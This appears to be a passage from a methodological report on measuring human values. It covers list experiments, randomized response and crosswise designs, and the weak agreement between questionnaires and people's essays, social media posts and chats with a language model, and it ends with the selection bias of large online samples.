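But the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%, which includes the direct answer of 20%. Even if the researchers knew the direct figure exactly, they would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap.

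The estimate also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the others (*no design effects*) and that people count the sensitive statement truthfully (*no liars*). Both assumptions can fail. In one experiment on dislike of immigrants, left-leaning respondents who saw immigrants on the list of groups reported disliking fewer groups on average than those who didn't, so the estimated share who disliked immigrants was negative. They may have lowered their whole count to avoid seeming to dislike immigrants. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom all the statements apply, because the maximum count reveals the sensitive answer.

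Even when both assumptions hold, the list only hides respondents' answers from other people. Respondents still decide privately whether the sensitive statement is true of them, so the list does not correct for self-deception.

This protection makes the estimates less precise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents and typical lists, the variance of a list experiment is about 14 times that of a direct question, so matching the direct question's precision would take 28,000 people. The variance is higher because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the harmless ones add noise to everyone's count.

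Because of this noise, a biased direct question can still be more accurate than an indirect one. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the break-even bias at 5.6 points for 1,000 respondents and 3.9 points for 2,000. If the bias is smaller than that, asking directly is usually more accurate. Researchers can roughly halve the variance of the indirect estimate by giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them.

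Blair and colleagues compare direct and list answers to two questions from a survey of 1,927 people in Kenya after the 2007 election. The two methods gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a politician or party, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for how many had voted a certain way because of it. Apparently respondents were willing to report the money but not its influence on their vote.

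### Randomized response and other indirect designs

*Randomized response* protects people with chance. In one version, each respondent privately rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 must say "yes", those who roll a 6 must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual, but researchers know how many forced answers to expect:

share with the trait = (share saying yes − p_yes) / (1 − p_yes − p_no)

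Here p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of a forced "yes" and a forced "no", both 1/6. If 30% say "yes", the estimate is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. The estimate's variance is about three times that of a direct question, but much lower than that of a list experiment. The method relies on people following the instructions, and some who roll a 1 refuse to say "yes" to something shameful that they didn't do.

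The *crosswise model* avoids forced answers. Respondents get a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. If p is the probability of a "yes" to the harmless question, the formula is:

share with the trait = (share saying "same" + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

When p is 0.16, 70.4% of respondents answering "same" implies that 20% have the trait. Neither answer looks like the safe one, so respondents should be less tempted to lie.

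*Endorsement experiments* measure a sensitive opinion without asking for it directly. Researchers describe the same policy to everyone but vary who they say supports it. If people like a road-building plan less when they hear that a certain militia backs it, the drop measures their attitude to the militia. The design works best for opinions about groups and leaders, and the result is a shift in approval rather than the percentage of people who hold the opinion. Chupilkin has applied both list and endorsement experiments to language models in *Hidden Topics* (2026) and *Geopolitical alignment* (2026).

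The Implicit Association Test measures reaction times. A person sorts words and pictures with two keys. In one round, pictures of gay couples share a key with pleasant words, and in another they share it with unpleasant words. Someone who sorts faster in the second round gets a score that indicates a bias against gay people. Such scores are hard to fake, which might help with self-deception, but psychologists dispute what the speed difference means. It may reflect the person's own attitude, or just familiarity with a stereotype that the person rejects. Scores are also only weakly related to how individuals behave. Blair and colleagues add that researchers in this field regard implicit and explicit attitudes as different. Replacing a questionnaire with a reaction-time test therefore changes the research question. An automatic association is a questionable guide for a developer who wants to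 know which values people would stand by on reflection.

### A list experiment on sexual orientation

In *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) used list experiments to test whether people answer anonymous online surveys honestly. In November 2012, they recruited 2,516 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants' median age was 26 and fewer than 16% were Republicans, so they were not typical of Americans overall.

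Half the participants counted how many of four harmless statements applied to them and then answered a sensitive question directly. The other half counted how many of five statements applied, the same four plus the sensitive one. Each of the eight sensitive questions had its own list. One list covered remembering the day of the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster, playing a lot of video games as a child, wanting to legalise marijuana, and having voted for a candidate who opposed abortion. The researchers chose pairs of statements that rarely apply to the same person. For example, someone old enough to remember the disaster was unlikely to have played a lot of video games as a child. This kept most totals near the middle, which reduced noise and left fewer than 7% of participants with a count of zero or five on any question.

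In April 2015, the researchers asked 2,881 people four more questions. The table gives the results for all twelve questions. The last column shows the change in percentage points when people answered through the list, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Answer | Direct question | Change with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3% | +7.3 ± 7.0 |
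| Attracted to the same sex | 13.9% | +1.3 ± 7.1 |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | +10.1 ± 7.5 |
| Against legal recognition of same-sex marriage | 18.8% | +4.2 ± 6.2 |
| Not happy to have a lesbian, gay or bisexual manager | 16.2% | +10.8 ± 7.4 |
| Discrimination in hiring should not be illegal | 14.4% | +10.3 ± 6.5 |
| Gay people should not be allowed to adopt | 12.9% | +5.9 ± 6.7 |
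| People can change their orientation if they choose | 22.2% | −7.0 ± 6.9 |
| Not happy to have a gay co-worker (2015) | 9.7% | +9.7 ± 6.1 |
| Small businesses should be free to refuse gay customers (2015) | 19.8% | −4.4 ± 6.6 |
| Wrong to be open about one's orientation at work (2015) | 9.4% | about 0 ± 5.8 |
| Gay and transgender people should avoid working with children (2015) | 18.0% | −9.3 ± 6.3 |

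Coffman and colleagues conclude that surveys substantially underestimate hostility to gay people, especially at work. They report that people were 67% more likely to express disapproval of a gay manager when the list hid their individual answers. This figure is the 10.8-point difference in the table divided by the 16.2% who disapproved openly. All participants answered anonymously on their own computers, so anonymity alone evidently didn't make everyone candid.

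Answers to two questions shifted significantly the other way. With the list, fewer people said that sexual orientation can be changed, and fewer wanted gay people kept away from children. The researchers suggest that some participants thought it tolerant to say people are free to change their orientation, and that others wanted to appear protective of children. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. If a shift in either direction can be explained by the removal of a social pressure, the direction is a weak test of whether the list removed one.

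The researchers also ran a placebo test with eight questions that nobody has a reason to lie about. Seven showed no significant difference between the list and the direct question. On the eighth, which asked whether the participant's birthday fell on an odd-numbered day, the share of "yes" answers fell by 11.3 points. A difference that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in fifty sets of eight tests. The birthday question used the same four harmless statements as the question about a gay manager, which showed an effect of almost the same size. When the researchers tried those statements again with a question about contact lenses, the difference was only 1.2 points. The result on gay co-workers gives the finding about managers some separate support, but that finding is less certain than its margin suggests.

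Undercounting could also explain part of the results. On nine of the twelve sensitive items, people with the long list counted fewer statements than the direct answers predicted. Several of the hostile answers in the table are a "no" to a friendly statement, such as being happy with a gay manager, so anyone who loses track and counts too few looks more hostile. Coffman and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that the method works better when the sensitive answer is "no", but undercounting would produce much the same pattern. On the placebo questions, "yes" answers fell by about 2 points on average. Undercounting of that size could account for some of the smaller changes in the table, but not for those of around 10 points.

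The size of the bias may also vary between groups. Among Christians, the list raised the measured share who were not heterosexual by 12.9 points, while among people with no religion it made no difference. This would make sense if Christians expected more disapproval, but the difference between the two groups is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 16 points. On same-sex marriage, hidden opposition appeared mainly among Democrats, whose measured opposition doubled from 10% to 20% when they were asked indirectly. Republicans opposed it more openly. If these differences are real, survey averages understate an attitude and also misrepresent which groups hold it.

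### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017, including unpublished ones, and analysed 264 with both a direct and an indirect estimate. They subtracted the indirect estimate from the direct one, so a negative number means that people admitted to less when asked directly.

| Topic | Expected distortion | Direct minus list, in points (95% interval) | Experiments |
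|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |
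| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 (−8 to +6) | 16 |

The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues. Social pressure against open racism is strong in many places, yet people admitted to about as much prejudice when asked directly as they did through a list. Perhaps respondents hold the views they report, at least on the narrow questions in these experiments. But the list may not make them feel safe, or they may want to impress themselves rather than others.

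Individual questions can also be substantially biased even when the average bias is near zero. For prejudice about sexual orientation, Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias of 95% of comparable questions lies between −22 and +20 points. The 10-point effects that Coffman and colleagues found are well within that range.

Many of the experiments were also too small to reveal much. In 98 of the 264, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list did, and only 59 were large enough to detect a typical bias reliably. Blair and colleagues cautiously conclude that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely for most topics. A developer could still care about a bias of 5 points, and list experiments provide little evidence about whether one exists.

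### Indirect answers compared with the truth

Nearly all of this evidence assumes that a higher estimate of something shameful is a more honest one. Höglinger and Jann tested that assumption by giving people a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 people on Mechanical Turk, gave each a chance to win a $2 bonus in one of two dice games, and analysed the results for 6,152. In the first game, players privately predicted the roll of an online die and then reported whether they had been right. Since one guess in six is right by chance, the researchers could estimate that about 25% of players cheated. In the second, players won if they rolled a six. The computer recorded the roll, so the researchers knew who had lied, and only about 5% had. They then asked all the players, either directly or using randomized response or the crosswise model, whether they had reported honestly.

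In the prediction game, only about 10% of the cheaters confessed when asked directly. Two forms of randomized response did little better. The crosswise model appeared to be clearly the best method, with an estimated cheating rate of 15%, compared with less than 5% for every other method.

But many of those extra confessions came from honest players. The crosswise model identified 28% of the cheaters and falsely implicated 10.7% of the honest players. Since three quarters of the players were honest, about 8 of the 15 percentage points came from honest players and about 7 from cheaters. In the other game, the method falsely implicated 11.9% of honest players and put the cheating rate at about 13%, well over twice the true rate. Neither form of randomized response improved on direct questions there either, and the version with forced answers produced a slightly negative estimate of the cheating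 rate.

Confusion could easily cause this. Someone who doesn't follow the crosswise instructions and picks a response at random says "same" half the time, which the formula converts into a 50% chance of guilt. If about a fifth of honest players did this, the false positive rate would be close to what Höglinger and Jann observed. They also suspect confusion but couldn't confirm it.

Supporters of the crosswise model have since defended it. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about risky behaviour in traffic and told some of them to make a good impression. The instruction severely distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. This is good evidence that the method is hard to fake, but weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because random answers wouldn't respond to the instruction either. Meisters, Hoffmann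 and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, tried to separate honest admissions from random ones and report evidence in favour of the method. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (2020), by the same three researchers, tests whether these safeguards reduce false positives. Until others confirm that they do, a high crosswise estimate is poor grounds for calling the public dishonest.

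List experiments have a somewhat better record. In at least one comparison with a known total, their estimates were more accurate than those from direct questions, though with wider margins of error. Blair and colleagues also report that 160 of 166 list experiments passed a statistical test for design effects. But a total can be correct because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as the dice game showed, and a noisy experiment can easily pass the test even when design effects are present.

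### Topics that deserve distrust

The meta-analysis gives separate estimates only for topics with enough list experiments, and none of these is a basic value such as benevolence or power. When people rate such values, they may exaggerate how much they care about others and play down their wish for status. Centring doesn't correct for someone who inflates only their ratings of admirable values.

Psychologists sometimes try to identify such people with a desirability scale, which asks about conduct that few manage all the time, such as never being rude. They treat a high score as a sign of flattering answers. Schwartz and his colleagues argued in 1997 that these scores reflect people's actual values more than a habit of giving flattering answers. People who value conformity try harder to be polite, so they can score high without lying. In their data, people with high scores tended to give more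 weight to values of social harmony, such as conformity, and less to values such as stimulation. If they are right, correcting a values questionnaire for these scores would remove real differences between people.

The argument is a good reason not to "correct" an individual's profile, but a weaker reason to trust averages. Someone eager to please might also claim to value conformity, so the correlation fits both explanations. And if everyone exaggerated benevolence by the same amount, the exaggeration wouldn't correlate with anything but would still raise the average that a developer uses as a reference.

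The gaps between ratings roughly show how much this matters. The New Zealand students rated benevolence nearly 2.5 points above power on the six-point scale, and only a very large distortion could reverse that order. They rated universalism only half a point above achievement, a gap that a modest wish to look caring could produce. Survey rankings are therefore less trustworthy for values rated close together than for values rated far apart.

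For other topics, the four conditions of Blair and colleagues are a better guide to which answers to distrust than how delicate the subject sounds. Confidence in an authoritarian government meets all four, and the list experiments also suggest that people misreport it, so those answers deserve the most distrust. In the World Values Survey wave of 2012–13, 93% of Chinese respondents supported the central government, and a model that reproduced this figure might be reproducing respondents' caution rather than their views. The next least trustworthy answers are those about illegal or shameful conduct, stigmatised facts about oneself, and how one would personally treat a gay colleague. General opinions about other groups seem more trustworthy on average, if respondents have no reason to fear the consequences of their answers.

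The audience matters most when developers compare countries. If Swedes and Germans exaggerate their tolerance equally, the measured difference between them is still correct. But if a Swede can criticise the government freely and a Chinese respondent cannot, part of the measured difference in their political values comes from the different risks of answering honestly.

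## The same people's questionnaires and own words

Researchers can also check a person's questionnaire answers against what that person writes elsewhere. A gap between a national survey and a large collection of posts may only mean that different people answered and posted. Comparing answers and writing from the same person rules out that explanation.

In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues conclude that questionnaires give an inadequate picture of a person's values, and that the person's own language is a better guide to how they behave.

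### Two essays and a questionnaire

The first study produced the 767 pairs of essays that Ponizovskiy and colleagues later used to test their dictionary. In the summer of 2014, participants recruited through Mechanical Turk wrote one essay about their values and another about their past week, spending at least six minutes on each. They also completed the Schwartz Value Survey, and the order of the three tasks was random.

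The researchers used the *meaning extraction method* to find themes in the essays' own words, rather than sorting the essays into Schwartz's ten values. A program first drops rare words and function words, such as "the" and "of". It then looks for words that tend to occur in the same essays. If people who write "God" also tend to write "church", "Bible" and "faith", those words form a theme, which the researchers name. Finally, the program calculates the percentage of each essay's words that belong to each theme. Someone who uses four empathy words in a 100-word essay scores 4% for empathy.

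The values essays produced 16 themes, including faith, empathy, work and honesty. The essays about the past week produced 27, including chores, gaming and pet care.

Some value themes matched the questionnaire in sensible ways. For example, people who wrote more about religion rated tradition higher and self-direction lower. But most of the correlations were weak, and the work theme wasn't noticeably related to any of the ten values, not even achievement. Boyd and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaire misses much of what people care about.

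### Participant Z

Boyd and colleagues' main example is Participant Z, whose values essay is 84 words long. Z tries to behave morally towards everyone, enjoys talking to people who are in the mood for it, works hard to make money honestly, and stays positive. On the questionnaire, Z's centred scores were 0.88 for self-direction, 0.61 for hedonism and −1.72 for power, and the other seven were within about a third of a point of Z's average. They see no particularly strong values in these scores. They find much clearer principles in the essay, where Z scored 4.76% for work (sample average 1.10%) and 5.95% for growth (sample average 2.48%).

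These essay scores come from very few words. In an 84-word essay, each word counts for 1.19%, so the work score comes from four words. The theme's example words include "work", "hard" and "best". Z wrote "work hard" once and "best" twice, but the second "best" is in "hoping for the best", which has nothing to do with work. The growth score comes from five words, "life" three times and "live" twice. "Money", which Z wants to earn honestly, counts towards a theme called indulgence.

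Readers of the essay learn something about Z from its sentences, not from its theme scores. The questionnaire is also more informative than Boyd and colleagues acknowledge. It suggests that Z cares a lot about independence and very little about power, neither of which the essay mentions. The essay adds honesty and a cheerful outlook, which the questionnaire's ten scores don't measure separately.

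### Does language predict behaviour better?

The claim about behaviour comes from comparing both records with the 27 themes in the essays about the past week. Boyd and colleagues counted a link whenever one measure accounted for at least 1% of the variation in another (R² ≥ .01), a low threshold equivalent to a correlation of 0.1. By this standard, the questionnaire values were linked to 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, and the themes from the essays about values were linked to 14.

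But there were 16 essay themes and only ten questionnaire values, so the essays had more chances to show a link with behaviour. The published results show about 15 links among the 270 possible pairs of questionnaire value and behaviour, and about 24 among the 432 pairs of essay theme and behaviour. Both rates are between 5% and 6%, so a typical essay theme was no better at predicting behaviour than a typical questionnaire value. The questionnaire's links were concentrated on fewer behaviours, probably because its values overlap. For example, people who rate tradition high tend to rate hedonism low, so both scores often correlate with the same behaviour.

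This many tests would produce some links by chance, but too few to explain the difference between 6 and 14. With 767 people, two unrelated measures would reach a correlation of 0.1 about once in 180 tries, which implies one or two chance links for the questionnaire and two or three for the essays.

A more serious problem is that the essay themes and the behaviour themes both come from the person's own writing, usually from the same sitting. Some people mention their children whatever the question. "Child" is an example word for both a value theme about raising a family and a behaviour theme about family care, so a parent who uses it in both essays helps to create a link between the two themes. Repeated words can't link the questionnaire scores to the behaviour themes in this way, because those scores come from ratings.

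Boyd and colleagues partly answer this. Their participants also filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about their recent behaviour, and the results corresponded very strongly with the essays. The essays therefore seem to reflect what people did as well as how they write. Using the questionnaire answers as the outcome would make a fairer test, although they are also self-reports.

People state their values in the values essay, so the study mainly supports asking open questions. Someone might answer "be a good mother", which no list of ten values would capture in that form. The study offers much less support for inferring values from text that people wrote for other reasons.

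### The Facebook study

The second study did use such text. Boyd and colleagues counted words from the values essay lists in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words. Of these users, 1,260 had also completed the Schwartz Value Survey.

The updates agreed with the questionnaire even less than the essays had. The honesty theme, for example, had correlated with benevolence in the essays but correlated with none of the ten values in the updates. Boyd and colleagues point out that people on Facebook aren't trying to list their values. They also suggest that the values in the questionnaire may matter less in everyday life than researchers have assumed. But the weaker agreement could equally be due to the word lists, since words like "best" and "life" are weak evidence of a guiding principle even in an essay about values, and weaker evidence in an everyday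 post such as a birthday greeting.

The researchers then extracted 30 new themes from the updates, such as religiosity, sports and cooking, and treated them as signs of behaviour and everyday thought, though some, such as severe weather, are hardly behaviours. The essay-derived value themes were linked to many of these themes and the questionnaire to few. But the scores for the value themes and the behaviour themes came from the same updates. The researchers removed from the behaviour themes any word that also appeared in the value themes, so "God" couldn't count twice. That still left "Lord", "Jesus" and "worship", which people tend to use in the same posts as "God". Much of the result may therefore mean only that people who post about a subject use several of its words.

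### How closely the two records agree

Other researchers have measured the agreement directly by testing, for each value, whether people who rate it higher than others do on a questionnaire also express it more in writing. Several have used the Personal Values Dictionary. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, translated and expanded it, then tried it on 230 Chinese speakers who wrote about their guiding principles and the activities they would like to pursue. Fischer and colleagues ran two studies besides the one with seven life events, and summarise the results from the dictionary's makers.

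| Text | Correlation with the same person's questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Essays on values and the past week (dictionary's makers) | 0.12 to 0.31 for most values |
| Facebook updates (dictionary's makers) | 0.10 to 0.16 for most values |
| Essays on principles and desired activities, 230 people (Chen and Ye) | −0.11 to 0.19 |
| Seven central life events, 152 people (Fischer and colleagues) | 0.12 on average |
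| One positive experience and one challenge, 106 people (Fischer and colleagues) | 0.07 on average |
| Stories prompted by ambiguous material, 150 people (Fischer and colleagues) | 0.01 on average |

The correlations are highest for essays in which people wrote partly about their values, as one would expect if those essays are closer to a questionnaire. The Chinese essays are a partial exception, since self-direction, stimulation, benevolence and universalism agreed weakly with the questionnaire, and security and tradition didn't agree at all. Chen and Ye suggest that Chinese expressions often combine values that Schwartz separates. The phrase for filial piety, for instance, covers both caring for one's parents and upholding tradition.

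Noise lowers all these figures. Two measures that captured exactly the same thing apart from noise would correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Schwartz reports a reliability of 0.57 for the 21-item questionnaire, and the year-to-year reliability of bloggers' dictionary scores is 0.32, so the ceiling would be √(0.57 × 0.32), or about 0.43. A measured correlation of 0.12 would then correspond to an underlying one of 0.12 / 0.43, or about 0.28. This estimate is rough because the two reliabilities come from different samples and measure different kinds of consistency, but it suggests that the records would still disagree a good deal even without noise.

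A program can do better if it learns which words go with which questionnaire scores. In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (2014), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues collected questionnaires from 799 Reddit users, who had written an average of about 20,000 words each. People who scored high on conservation swore less and wrote more about their families. Predictions from word use correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.35 to 0.41 for the study's five broad groups of values.

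Those correlations are too high because the researchers calculated them on the same users they had used to fit the model. They also tested whether a program could tell users in the top half for a value from those in the bottom half, using people it hadn't learned from. Given one user from each half, the best programs ranked the right one higher 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that word use is not enough to classify individuals accurately.

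In *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) report much higher figures, from 72% to 87%, for 125 students in Singapore. They added local Singlish words to the word lists, used the students' Facebook profiles as well as their posts, and accounted for correlations between values. A commercial IBM tool scored only 47% to 59% on the same students, so a method developed on one community can be close to useless in another. The best figures are probably inflated, because the sample was small and Silva and colleagues chose some settings, such as the number of word categories, according to what worked best on those same students.

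### A model reads a month of chats

All of these methods count words, whereas a language model can interpret whole sentences. In "AI and My Values", by Yun and colleagues, 20 participants chatted with a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Each participant sent it 159 messages on average over about three and a half weeks, and the model had to predict their answers to all 57 items of the longest Portrait Values Questionnaire.

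The predictions exactly matched the person's own answers 30% of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. After combining the results by value, Yun and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.58, which they call moderate.

That figure isn't comparable to the correlations in the table above, although it looks far better. Nearly everyone puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so a model could get the usual order of values right with little information about the individual. For example, the New Zealand students' average ratings and the average content of their life stories put the ten values in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But individual students' scores on the two records correlated at only 0.12.

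Chance-corrected agreement, calculated for each value, is a better measure of how well the predictions match individuals. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average across the 19 values was about 0.25. Agreement was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and close to zero for societal security (0.08) and independent thinking (0.01). Three quarters of the predictions for independent thinking were within a point of the person's answer, but evidently a model that guessed a typical answer for everyone would have done about as well.

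Participants also saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on the questionnaire and one on the chats, and chose the one that described them better. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) chose the questionnaire chart. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about half to 90%. The comparison also favours the questionnaire, because people who gave flattering answers would probably recognise and prefer the chart based on them. One participant described inaccurate survey answers as a way to "make yourself feel better".

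The questionnaire did better on subjects that never came up in the chats. One man rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2 because he hadn't talked about it. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the model again predicted 2. The model also read too much into small details. It used one participant's remark about a cheap but good kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth, which he had rated 5.

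The chats did better when the questionnaire itself had caused the error. One participant realised she had misread some of the leadership items. Another thought Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale, and said she might answer more decisively a second time, as the model had. A third found the model most accurate on items where his own answer would have been "it depends".

These changes of mind are hard to interpret, because participants were reading the model's explanations at the time. The man who had rated national security 5 read an explanation saying that he never really thought about it, and agreed. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have disowned a value he holds because the explanation was fluent.

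The chats had a slight advantage in a different test. The model answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters as if it were the participant, and participants rated how much each answer was like them. On a scale from 0 to 100%, answers based on the chats averaged 77%, answers based on the questionnaire 73%, and answers based on random values 51%. But the chats also gave the model each person's tone and personal details, such as a fear of heights, which can make an answer sound like someone without reflecting their priorities any better. The questionnaire result is perhaps more useful to a developer, because the model had only 19 numbers about each person.

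### Different values with different people

The agreement may be weak partly because people express different priorities to different people. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) analysed 79 chat histories from 18 people, with a separate value profile for each friend, relative or group they wrote to. A program given only the values that a language model found in a conversation identified which chat the conversation came from 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. One student expressed more power and less benevolence in a project he led, and the reverse in a project where he was an ordinary member.

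Before they saw any results, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than another. When their answers weren't neutral, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the differences are real, although the questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each participant.

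The participants also completed a values questionnaire, which Koo and colleagues discussed with them in interviews but didn't compare statistically with the chats. One person said the chats from his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire. Another said he valued achievement far more than he expressed in his messages. Both his questionnaire and his messages could be accurate, since the questionnaire is about life in general and the messages cover only what came up with the people he was writing to. Several participants said they saved important conversations for calls or meetings, which leave no text. An assistant that learned a user's values from work messages alone could therefore mistake the demands of the job for the user's priorities and apply them in advice about family or friends.

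## Reddit and social media posts as evidence of a population's values

Posts are a poor guide to any one writer's values, but averaging many of them cancels out much of the noise, so a large collection might still describe a country's values well. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Reddit by comparing the values expressed in subreddits, the site's topic-based forums, with survey results for US states and 32 countries.

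### How the Reddit study read values

Borenstein and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments from January to August 2022. They dropped texts with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes and kept at most 1,000 texts from each subreddit. That left about 8.9 million texts from 11,616 subreddits.

Two classifiers then score the texts. The first estimates the probability that a text concerns each of Schwartz's ten values. If the probability for a value is above 0.5, the second scores the text's stance toward that value from −1 (opposes it) to 1 (supports it). A subreddit's mention score for a value is the average probability over all its texts, and its stance score is the average stance over the texts with a probability above 0.5.

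Suppose a forum has four posts, and the first classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for tradition. The forum's mention score is 0.5. If the first two posts have stances of −0.6 and 0.2, the forum's stance score is −0.2. These scores indicate that posts on the forum mention tradition a good deal and are, overall, slightly against it.

The first classifier learned from short scenarios and debate arguments, and the second from the scenarios alone. Neither kind of text reads much like Reddit, so the researchers checked both classifiers on Reddit texts. Three people ranked sets of three texts by how strongly each concerned a value. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63, and the first classifier's ranking correlated with their average at 0.51. Stance was harder to judge. Two people labelled it in 200 texts, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.47 overall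 but −0.27, worse than chance, for self-direction. After they had settled their disagreements, the second classifier scored 0.72 against their labels, where 1 is perfect. Among its mistakes, it labelled a complaint about crypto traders making money from a war as support for power.

Borenstein and colleagues also found that subreddits with similar descriptions had similar values, with an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random pairs. But subreddits with similar descriptions cover similar subjects, so a classifier that detected only the subject would pass this test too.

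### Fifty states and 32 countries

For the US, the researchers compared the mention score for tradition in each state's subreddits with Pew Research Center surveys. The score correlated at 0.63 with how religious the state's residents are and at 0.55 with how conservative they are. With only 50 states, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, but even a correlation of 0.4 would mean that the posts contain real information about the state's residents. The researchers tested only one of the ten values this way, and they chose it because they expected a link.

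The country comparison covered all ten values. Borenstein and colleagues took the 49 countries in a questionnaire study, looked for subreddits used by each country's residents, and kept the 32 countries with at least 250 suitable texts. They collected up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments from each, machine-translated them into English where necessary, and ran the classifiers on them. The table gives the rank correlation between the Reddit scores and the questionnaire scores.

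| Value | Correlation across 32 countries |
|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.22 |
| Stimulation | 0.16 |
| Security | 0.10 |
| Hedonism | 0.04 |
| Universalism | 0.01 |
| Conformity | −0.04 |
| Self-direction | −0.12 |
| Achievement | −0.16 |
| Power | −0.21 |
| Benevolence | −0.31 |
| Average | −0.03 |

With 32 countries, correlations weaker than about 0.35 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, and all ten are weaker than that. The negative correlation for benevolence is therefore weak evidence that countries that value benevolence more post about it less. One or two values could still have a modest positive link, but five of the correlations are positive and five are negative, which is roughly what we would expect if stated values and posts were unrelated.

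Borenstein and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reddit users may differ from the people who answered the questionnaires, and people may react to one another online in ways they don't when filling in a form. They conclude that nobody should use online behaviour as a direct proxy for a population's values without closer study. They also cite a study that applied word lists to tweets from known locations and likewise found no correlation with surveys.

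They didn't test these explanations, and there are others. Machine translation may have changed the texts, and a score based on 250 of them is noisy. It helps to split the gap between text and population into parts:

value found in posts − population's value = (posters' value − population's value) + (value in their posts − posters' value) + (value found by the reader − value in their posts)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts add up exactly. The parts correspond to who posts, what those people write, and how a person or program reads it.

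### Who posts

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error that comes from a non-random sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, and ρ is the correlation between having the trait and being in the sample.

The formula can be derived by assigning everyone in the population a 1 if they posted and a 0 if they didn't. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between this number and the trait, divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 number is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It is an identity, so it holds however the sample came about.

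In a country where half the adults put fairness to strangers above personal success, σ is 0.5. If 1% of adults post, and the correlation ρ between posting and putting fairness first is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5, or about 0.025. The posts would show 52.5% instead of 50%. A small difference in posting rates is enough to produce this correlation, such as 1.05% among people who put fairness first and 0.95% among everyone else.

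A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives an *effective sample size* of about 400. In a country with 230 million adults, the developer would learn about as much from the posts of 2.3 million people as from 400 people picked at random. Meng found a negative correlation of about this size for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election, so the example is realistic for surveys that people can decline. The bias on social media could easily be larger. If people who put fairness first posted at twice the rate of everyone else, the estimate from the posts would be 67%, and the effective sample size would be nine.

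If ten times as many people posted, in the same proportions, the result would still be 52.5%, but the calculated margin of error would shrink, making the wrong answer look more certain. For 2.3 million people, the usual standard error is 0.03 points, so an error of 2.5 points is about 75 standard errors. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a poll for the 2024 US election. If ρ and f stay fixed, a poll's error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of its sample size.

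Random sampling works because it keeps ρ very small, around 0.00007 in a population of 230 million. Analysts who can't sample at random usually weight their data by characteristics such as age and gender. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the standard calculation of effective sample size accounts for the noise that weights add but ignores any selection bias that remains after weighting. Reddit accounts are mostly anonymous, so even basic weights are hard to construct.

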